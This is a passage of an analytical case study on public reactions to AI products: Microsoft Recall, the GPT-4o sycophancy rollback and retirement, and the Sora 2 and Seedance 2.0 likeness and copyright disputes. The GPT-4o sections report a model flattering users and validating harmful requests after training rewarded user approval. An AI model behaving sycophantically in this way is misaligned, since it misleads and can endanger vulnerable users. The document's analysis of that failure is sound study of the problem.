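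Microsoft's enthusiasm for the product has been less steady. After the release it kept adding features to Recall, including a new home page and a way to export data to other companies' apps, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft plans to revamp Recall in Windows 11 with these new features*. But in January 2026 Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to rework the idea, perhaps under another name. Microsoft has not confirmed this. Recall's reach is also small. In September 2026, under 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. That month Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* relayed a Windows Central report that PC makers were dropping the Copilot+ label, which Recall's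 launch had tarnished.

In October 2026 reporters found that Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that takes no automatic screenshots and saves only what the user puts in it. People have to install it themselves. This goes further than opt-in, because the user chooses each item. The early reaction was still rather negative, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

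Context Vault may also fall short of Microsoft's 2024 promise that Recall would process everything on the device. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reported that the test version can use AI models in the cloud and could let other companies' AI tools read what it holds. Microsoft has not announced the app or said how it would protect the data, and Huculak found no evidence that the app will replace Recall. A brief German item from 9 November, *Windows 11* (2026), suggests instead that Microsoft plans to offer Recall more widely after making some changes.

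## GPT-4o, 2025–2026: a chatbot's personality changed, restored and retired

Recall's critics all wanted the product to record less, but ChatGPT's users made conflicting demands of OpenAI. In April 2025 they complained that the chatbot had started to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. In August it removed the underlying model, and so many users protested that a day later the company promised to bring it back. Both disputes concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had demonstrated with the Sky voice in May 2024 and which still generated most of ChatGPT's replies.

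### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It held no launch event because it expected users to notice little difference. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

In this case, users created the demo by posting screenshots of the replies. The chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people instead of being accurate. Some replies were dangerous. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

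By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which quickly softened the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It announced the reversal in its release notes on Tuesday 29 April, four days after the update had reached everyone. Sam Altman wrote "We missed the mark" in a post quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned to withdraw the update before users complained.

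### How approval entered the training

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that no single default personality could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

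OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account on 2 May. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on good replies written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The balance between the signals shapes the model's manner.

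The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies, which could tip training towards flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.85 to 0.63. If it counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training produces more flattery, although the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal.

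OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but it described the same effect. It believed that the changes had together weakened the primary signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In some cases memory made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

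### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In its safety tests, the company mostly checked for harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

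None of these release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had staff researching how models mirror users and encourage emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process. The only warning came from the expert testers, who chat with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

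OpenAI went with its good test results over a vague unease among its experts, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between two replies and how much they used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test. The company had relied on users' preferences before. When it announced an update in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but that how to measure and describe changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem.

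OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. In the company's defence, the testers who found the update odd could not name the problem, and OpenAI would release very little if it held back every update that some testers found odd.

### What became of the April promises

OpenAI kept the promise in its first post to let users choose among several default personalities. By January 2026 they could pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The company's promises of 2 May were about its own procedures, which are harder for outsiders to check.

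| Promise, 2 May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, but its report on GPT-5.1 that November has no section on sycophancy |
| Treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good | It released GPT-5.1 Instant despite slightly worse results on emotional reliance |
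| Add an opt-in "alpha" test phase in some cases | Hard to check from outside |
| Give expert testers' judgement more weight | Hard to check from outside |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | It added tests of emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, and later simulated long conversations |
| Better measure whether models follow the Model Spec | It added rules on emotional reliance to the Model Spec in October 2025, which is not the same as measuring compliance |
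| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | It announced many small changes of style, but the entries for early 2026 list no limitations |

The *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, gives the best evidence that the company acted on sycophancy. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to train the models against it. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and could provoke a bad reply. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live conversations, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

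These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the test, used a similar score in training and graded the results. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, warns that penalising detectable flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, but still calls the reduction a large short-term gain.

The April rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o, but the version OpenAI was still running in August scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement.

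OpenAI's promise to block launches faced a harder test in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1 Instant. By then the company was measuring emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the model as more conversational than its predecessor. It did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on the reliance test, and early measurements on real users pointed the same way, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it was investigating further. The release was defensible because the model still did better than the August version, but both results were the kind of imperfect signal the company had promised in May to act on.

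OpenAI's record of announcing changes is also mixed. In 2026 it published notes on changes as small as cutting teaser phrases from the end of replies. But in January it shortened the time one model spent thinking and accidentally reduced another setting. It did not mention this in the release notes until 4 February, when it corrected the error.

### GPT-4o removed and restored

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5, with no transition period. Existing chats reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers who paid for direct access kept the old models, but ordinary subscribers did not (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o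 for ChatGPT consumers*).

OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that cost was not the reason and that most of its 700 million weekly users only ever used the default model. GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right variant for each question automatically. On launch day the software that made the choice broke for several hours, and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (Willison). This fault may have caused some of the early complaints about quality.

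Many of the other complaints were about loss. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

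Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some users had given it a name, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

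Lai also looked at what turned private disappointment into protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% invoked rights. This suggests that some of the anger came from how OpenAI removed the model, separately from any affection for it. The evidence is modest, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who resent coercion may be more likely both to say "forced" and to talk about rights.

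Around noon in California on 8 August, one day after the launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. On 12 August he said that all paying users had it back in their menu, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users did not get it back. OpenAI's reversal still went further than Microsoft's response in 2023, when Bing users pleaded for the return of Sydney and received only longer chats.

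One day after publishing evidence that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than GPT-5, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back. In an interview with Heath in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Turley called the removal "a miss" and said he had been surprised by how strongly people felt about a model's personality.

In September OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models regardless of which model the user had selected, so people who chose the restored GPT-4o could no longer be sure of getting it. According to Wu, Turley confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. For people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant, these were the most important conversations. OpenAI made the switch for safety reasons and said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

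### "Plenty of notice"

On 12 August, Altman promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Turley was more cautious, telling Heath that OpenAI would "want to give people a heads up on when and how", as it already did for developers and large companies.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave subscribers 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which it did. The announcement met Turley's description in giving a date and explaining what would replace the model. It is doubtful that 15 days was "plenty", since in May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for another model, GPT-4.5, and 90 days for its reasoning model o3. Business and education customers who had built their own versions of ChatGPT on GPT-4o could keep using it in them until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

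OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not specify which users it was counting. If it meant all users, 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 would be about 700,000. That percentage would also understate the model's popularity among those who had access, because only paying customers could choose it. If OpenAI was counting only paying customers, the number would be far smaller.

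OpenAI also argued that its newer models now offered what GPT-4o's supporters had wanted, and said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts made by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, above its August level. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent; each post could count under two reasons. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so the figures describe a committed campaign, not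 ChatGPT's users in general.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, although the second protest was larger by this count. The company had given warning, had a milder replacement in place and believed that few people still used the model.

Developers also lost access to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to release an unchanging copy of the improved ChatGPT version within weeks. According to Wu, it never did, and on 17 February 2026 it removed the continually updated version from its developer service. The newest copy still available there dated from November 2024.

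### The argument over warmth

People wrote fiction with GPT-4o, talked through bad nights with it and built working routines around its habits, which is part of the case for keeping a warm chatbot. An adult who prefers a friendly assistant is not obviously making a mistake. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quoted, agreed that ChatGPT should handle life advice much more carefully, but pointed out that people who already relied on it could suffer from losing that support without warning.

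Warmth also differs from sycophancy, since a kind friend can call a plan foolish. Soon after the August protest, OpenAI tried to separate the two by making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small remarks such as "Good question". It said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it had not before.

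*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, questioned whether the newer ones had lost empathy. It linked the protest to research on grief over lost AI companions and doubted that users were rationally assessing a loss of capability. Grief may explain the reaction of users who mourned GPT-4o, but it fits less well with the work-related complaints Lai found.

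The case against GPT-4o is that the qualities people loved were hard to separate from the ones that harmed them. A model that agrees warmly is pleasant to talk to but bad at noticing when someone is losing touch with reality. Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. On this view, the protest is a sign of the danger. But this argument treats any defence of the product as a symptom, and people also protest the loss of software they merely find useful.

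In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his dependence on it and validated his suicidal thoughts. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in California that November, accusing the company of releasing GPT-4o too early despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. He died two weeks before the April update that OpenAI later withdrew, so his parents' case concerns the ordinary version of GPT-4o.

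OpenAI's own tests suggest that a chatbot can be made safer for users at risk of emotional reliance without becoming cold. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The August version of GPT-5 avoided prohibited replies about emotional reliance 51% of the time, and the October version, developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts, avoided them 98% of the time. The chattier GPT-5.1 did slightly worse, but later models improved. In a later test with simulated conversations, OpenAI reported scores of 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant, where 1 would mean no violations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports another decline that May, which was not statistically significant.

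These tests count replies that break OpenAI's rules, so they do not measure whether people come to depend on the chatbot. Someone could talk to it every night instead of to friends, and every reply could still follow the rules.

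## Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0, 2025–2026: real people and film characters in generated video

OpenAI launched Sora 2, its next big release, seven weeks after GPT-4o returned. The people who had campaigned for GPT-4o were its users, but many of those who objected to Sora 2 had a grievance whether or not they used the app, because other people were using it to make videos of them or of characters they owned.

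On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written prompt into a short video with matching speech and sound. It also released an iPhone app, called Sora, where users could post clips and rework each other's. OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Although the app opened by invitation and only in the United States and Canada, it reached a million downloads in under five days, according to a University of North Carolina law journal's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

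### Opt-in for people, opt-out for characters

OpenAI built the app around a feature that let users put themselves into videos. Users made a short recording of their face and voice while following instructions meant to prevent impersonation, according to Axios' launch-day article *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI called the result a "cameo" and later a "character", which is confusing because the dispute also involved cartoon characters.

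The owner of a cameo decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and remove any video that included them, including other people's unpublished drafts. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul took part willingly and called himself the first celebrity to do so, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review. OpenAI had tried the app the week before, only on staff who had chosen to appear, and reported that colleagues were making new friends through it.

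Under OpenAI's rules, the use of living people's likenesses was opt-in. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the same day, described "measures to block depictions of public figures" who had not made a cameo. Sora also refused uploaded photographs with people in them. Each video carried a visible watermark and hidden data recording its origin.

Film and television characters had the opposite rule. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora would make videos with copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (The Economic Times, 2025) quotes Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, as saying that OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases". Neither of OpenAI's launch posts mentions the opt-out. In the safety post, OpenAI offers only to honour takedown requests from creators who believe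 a video infringes their work. The post also says that Sora blocks music imitating living artists or existing works, but the app would readily generate SpongeBob SquarePants.

OpenAI set a stricter rule for real people's likenesses than for copyrighted characters, though the law might have suggested the reverse. Copyright is federal law and applies in every American state, whereas protection for a person's likeness varies by state, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that some states have none. The dispute over Sky had probably taught OpenAI to be careful with faces and voices. The company also had a commercial reason to be relaxed about cartoons, since familiar characters give users of a new app plenty of jokes to share.

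### Three days to a new rule for characters

Users immediately began making videos of copyrighted characters. The Verge's article *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* mentions "Nazi SpongeBob, criminal Pikachu" and the cartoon pair Rick and Morty philosophising about Sora. The animation site Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and that lawyers predicted copyright suits if the policy didn't change.

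On 3 October, three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced new rules in a blog post, *Sora update #1*. Rightsholders would get more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls", and could block their use entirely. OpenAI would also try sharing revenue with those who allowed it. Altman wrote that many rightsholders were excited by "interactive fan fiction" but wanted a say in it. He warned that some videos would still get through that shouldn't.

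He also wrote, "We of course spent a lot of time discussing this before launch". With Bing, Microsoft could plausibly argue that nobody in a laboratory would have held Roose's two-hour conversation. OpenAI, by contrast, had discussed who should control characters and must have considered that studios might object, but it still chose opt-out.

Asked a few days later why the policy had changed, Altman said there was a difference between "the theory of what it was going to feel like" and seeing the videos. He added, "It felt more different to images than people expected." He probably meant that OpenAI had expected people to react to video as they had to its image generators, which had also drawn famous characters. If so, the company expected objections but underestimated how strong they would be.

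A less charitable reading, captured by the title *Forgiveness Before Permission*, is that OpenAI launched with a loose rule so that the most entertaining videos would attract users, intending to tighten it once rights holders complained. Altman told readers in his post to expect "a very high rate of change" and said OpenAI would fix its missteps quickly. Nothing on record shows that OpenAI planned the retreat, but the two readings are hard to tell apart from outside because in both the company launches first, listens afterwards, and gains the same burst of attention.

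Altman's promise was loose, as he gave no date beyond "soon" and promised only something "similar to" opt-in. Pressure continued into the middle of the month. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated on OpenAI's service and across social media", according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). United Talent Agency, which represents actors and other performers, called the use of its clients' work without consent or payment "exploitation, not innovation".

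Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, made the best argument against any opt-out when he said it wasn't feasible for rightsholders to find every possible use of their material. A studio with a legal department might manage to register its best-known characters, but it could not watch every clip that users copied to other sites. An independent cartoonist might not know that the opt-out existed.

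By 20 October, OpenAI had made its promise more specific, saying it would block well-known characters on the app's public feed and remove existing videos that broke the new policy.

How much this public anger achieved is uncertain. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora with early YouTube, which was full of pirated material until a lawsuit pushed it to check every upload against copyrighted works. OpenAI changed its rules within three days and without a lawsuit, but Altman said the change came from talking to stakeholders, some of whom were companies that could sue. The jokes about SpongeBob probably made the problem visible sooner than a few lawyers' letters would have, but they were not the only reason to act.

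### Martin Luther King Jr.

Sora had an opt-in rule for likenesses, but dead people cannot opt in, and users soon made videos of many of them, including Michael Jackson, the children's television presenter Fred Rogers and the rapper Tupac Shakur. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, begged his fans to stop sending her generated videos of him, which she called "horrible slop".

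Sora 2 clips of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). King's daughter Bernice said the app was using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

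OpenAI maintained that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, and this was a reasonable argument. Film-makers, novelists and satirists portray dead people without asking their descendants, and a blanket ban would also stop a history teacher from generating a video of King at a lunch counter. The videos that upset the King family were harder to defend on those grounds. A realistic video of King robbing a shop is not commentary on anything he did, and a viewer who sees it on another site may not know that it came from an app used for making jokes.

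OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained, but the pause covered only him. AP (2026) later wrote that the crackdown on videos of public figures came "only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union". Sora therefore allowed videos of dead people unless their relatives objected, which favoured families with an organised estate and a famous name.

### Bryan Cranston's face and voice

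Sora users generated videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, although he had never made a cameo. The Verge's *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously* describes one clip that showed him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, 20 days after the launch, OpenAI published a joint statement with him, the union, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association.

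The statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces in full, says that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy for voice and likeness "from the start". Companies under criticism often make such claims, as Google did over Duplex. OpenAI's claim is better supported than Google's, because its safety post of 30 September had already promised to require consent for the use of a person's likeness and to block depictions of public figures.

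OpenAI intended Sora to generate SpongeBob, and the character's owners objected to that. Cranston and OpenAI agreed on the rule, but Sora failed to enforce it, so he did not win a new one. A company can fix a bad rule by announcing a different one, which anyone can read. It can only fix weak enforcement by building better filters, which outsiders have to test.

OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" without explaining how they had got past its filters. Its launch post said that Sora checked users' prompts, frames from the finished video, and transcripts of the speech, which suggests why filtering voices was difficult. A transcript contains only the words, so it cannot show whose voice is speaking. To stop GPT-4o from imitating people, OpenAI could compare the output with the one preset voice the user had chosen. Sora's videos could contain any voice, so a comparable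 filter would have to recognise every performer who had not consented to the use of their voice.

The rules for people and for characters also conflicted. Cranston played the lead character of *Breaking Bad*, so a realistic picture of the character also shows Cranston's face. Under the launch rules, a prompt naming the character would have been allowed unless the studio had opted out, but the resulting picture would have required Cranston to opt in. It is not known whether any of the Cranston clips began with such a prompt. But a company could hardly protect actors' faces while allowing live-action characters by default, so tightening the rule on characters must have made the rule on faces easier to enforce.

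In the statement, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its guardrails and would respond "expeditiously" to complaints. The Verge noted that OpenAI gave no specifics about how the app would change. Cranston thanked the company, and the signatories backed the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on digital replicas. Sean Astin, the union's president, said, "This policy must be durable".

TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* presents Cranston as one of the leaders of the protest. With a union and a major agency behind him, he was better placed than most victims, but famous people were also more exposed in one respect. A video model can produce an actor from his name because it has learned his face and voice from existing footage. To add a private person, a stranger would have to upload a picture, and Sora refused pictures of people at launch. ByteDance did not take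 the same precaution with Seedance 2.0 four months later.

### The Disney licence and the shutdown

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, to Sora for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, killing Disney deal*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the arrangement consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and involved no cash fee for the licence.

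The Disney deal was opt-in, since Disney picked the characters and signed a contract. It also supported part of what Altman had written in October, because at least one big rightsholder did want its characters in the app once it could set the terms. OpenAI might therefore have lost little by asking first, although Disney might have been slower to sign if Sora had not already proved popular.

The licence lasted little more than three months. On 24 March 2026, 175 days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, including its app, website and developer service, and that ChatGPT would also stop generating video. Disney withdrew, and no money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

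OpenAI attributed the closure to its need to focus and to growing demand for computing power, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). It said the Sora research team would continue working on simulations of the physical world, which could help robots learn practical tasks. The company did not mention deepfakes, actors or copyright.

The figures support OpenAI's explanation for shutting down Sora. Forbes estimated that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and an executive called this "currently completely unsustainable", according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). That rate comes to about $5.5 billion a year. New downloads were also 32% lower in December than in November, and Axios cited a 45% fall by January. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*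 (Field, 2026) reported that industry sources thought Sora lagged behind competing models.

The October promises may have contributed to the decline. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) argued that the guardrails "killed some of the interest in the app". This is plausible, because users who came to make videos of characters like Pikachu had less reason to stay once Sora refused. But novelty apps often fade without any change of rules, and nobody has separated the two effects. Cost would have been a problem even with a steady audience, because most users paid nothing at launch and each additional video added to OpenAI's expenses.

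### What the closure did to the promises

OpenAI announced Sora's closure 155 days after the joint statement with Cranston, in which it made its commitment on likeness. No reports from that period describe the company abandoning the commitment. But Astin wanted the policy to be durable, and the closure ended its test on Sora after only five months.

Some of the protections also depended on the app, which kept a list of the videos that included each cameo so that its owner could find and delete them. OpenAI switched off the app and website on 26 April, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete former users' data after any final download period ends. Deleting the recordings protects people who recorded their faces for OpenAI, but it doesn't affect clips that users had already saved or posted elsewhere, and the people in those clips no longer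 have a central place to take them down.

OpenAI had also said at launch that it kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Its closing notice does not mention them. If they depended on stored copies of the videos, tracing will become harder as the company deletes those copies. The watermark and the hidden data would remain, but somebody could remove both before posting a clip. Field quoted Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness as saying that the consequences would continue even if the app was gone.

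Altman wrote on 3 October that OpenAI would try out approaches in Sora and then apply the result "consistently across our products". That pledge formally remained in place after Sora closed. For voices, the company's developer service requires a speaker's recorded consent before a customer can clone their voice. For film characters, the fairest test of the pledge would be a new video product, and OpenAI may release one. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was considering bringing Sora back.

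Former Sora staff could also take their expertise to companies that are not bound by OpenAI's commitments. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, was founding a start-up with the former head of the Sora app. The start-up would train its own video models and try to win over film-makers. A business that wants Hollywood as its customer still has good reasons to follow those commitments.

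### Seedance 2.0 and the photograph that produced a voice

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 about four months after Sora 2, so it had time to learn from Sora's first weeks. Open testing began on 7 February 2026 on Jimeng, one of the company's AI services. The model accepts text and images and generates picture and sound together. It could produce a sequence of several shots from a single prompt within a minute, with the same person recognisable throughout.

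On the Monday, Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology outlet MediaStorm and known online as Tim, posted a video of what Seedance had generated from one photograph of him. Sixth Tone reported that it had reproduced his office, a view of him from behind and his voice, although he had not supplied a recording of it. Pan called the tool "terrifying".

A photograph gives some clues to a person's age and sex, but not enough to determine how their voice sounds, and a portrait does not show the back of the sitter's jacket. Most likely, the model had learned Pan's face, voice and surroundings together from the many videos he has published, and the photograph was enough to make it reproduce them. If so, Seedance was a threat mainly to people with a lot of footage online, because it would have had to invent a voice for anyone with none.

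Pan had used his own picture, but a stranger could have uploaded it without his consent. Voice-cloning tools such as OpenAI's Voice Engine needed a recording of the speaker. Here the user supplied no recording, so a rule about voice recordings would not have applied.

TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported that ByteDance had suspended the feature by Tuesday 10 February, within about a day of Pan's video and three days after the release. Nothing suggests that the company had already planned to withdraw it. The speed is as impressive as Google's with Duplex, and in one way more so, because ByteDance removed the feature instead of only promising to act. However, Sixth Tone described the restriction as temporary, so the company could still bring the feature back.

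### The studios' letters and the release abroad

ByteDance took much longer over film characters and film stars.

| Date, 2026 | Days after release | What ByteDance did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 3 | Suspended the feature that turned a photograph into a voice |
| by 16 February | 9 | Promised stronger safeguards after complaints from Hollywood |
| mid-March | about 35 | Put off the worldwide launch |
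| by 26 March | 47 | Began releasing the model abroad through its video editor, CapCut |
| 17 August | 191 | Signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association |

The most widely shared Seedance clip showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Others mixed film stars with characters from superhero movies and video games, and some drew millions of views, according to LexisNexis' *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*. The Motion Picture Association accused Seedance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". Ortutay (2026) reported in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* that Hollywood organisations objected to the use of actors' likenesses as well as to the copying of films. The screenwriter in her headline thought his profession was probably finished.

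Disney and Paramount Skydance sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop after users made videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and, once again, SpongeBob. Disney accused Seedance of "hijacking" its property, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). ByteDance answered that it was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards". It didn't say which characters or people Seedance would refuse to generate, so no one could check whether it kept its word. The statement also implied that safeguards were already in place when Seedance generated the video of Cruise punching Pitt.

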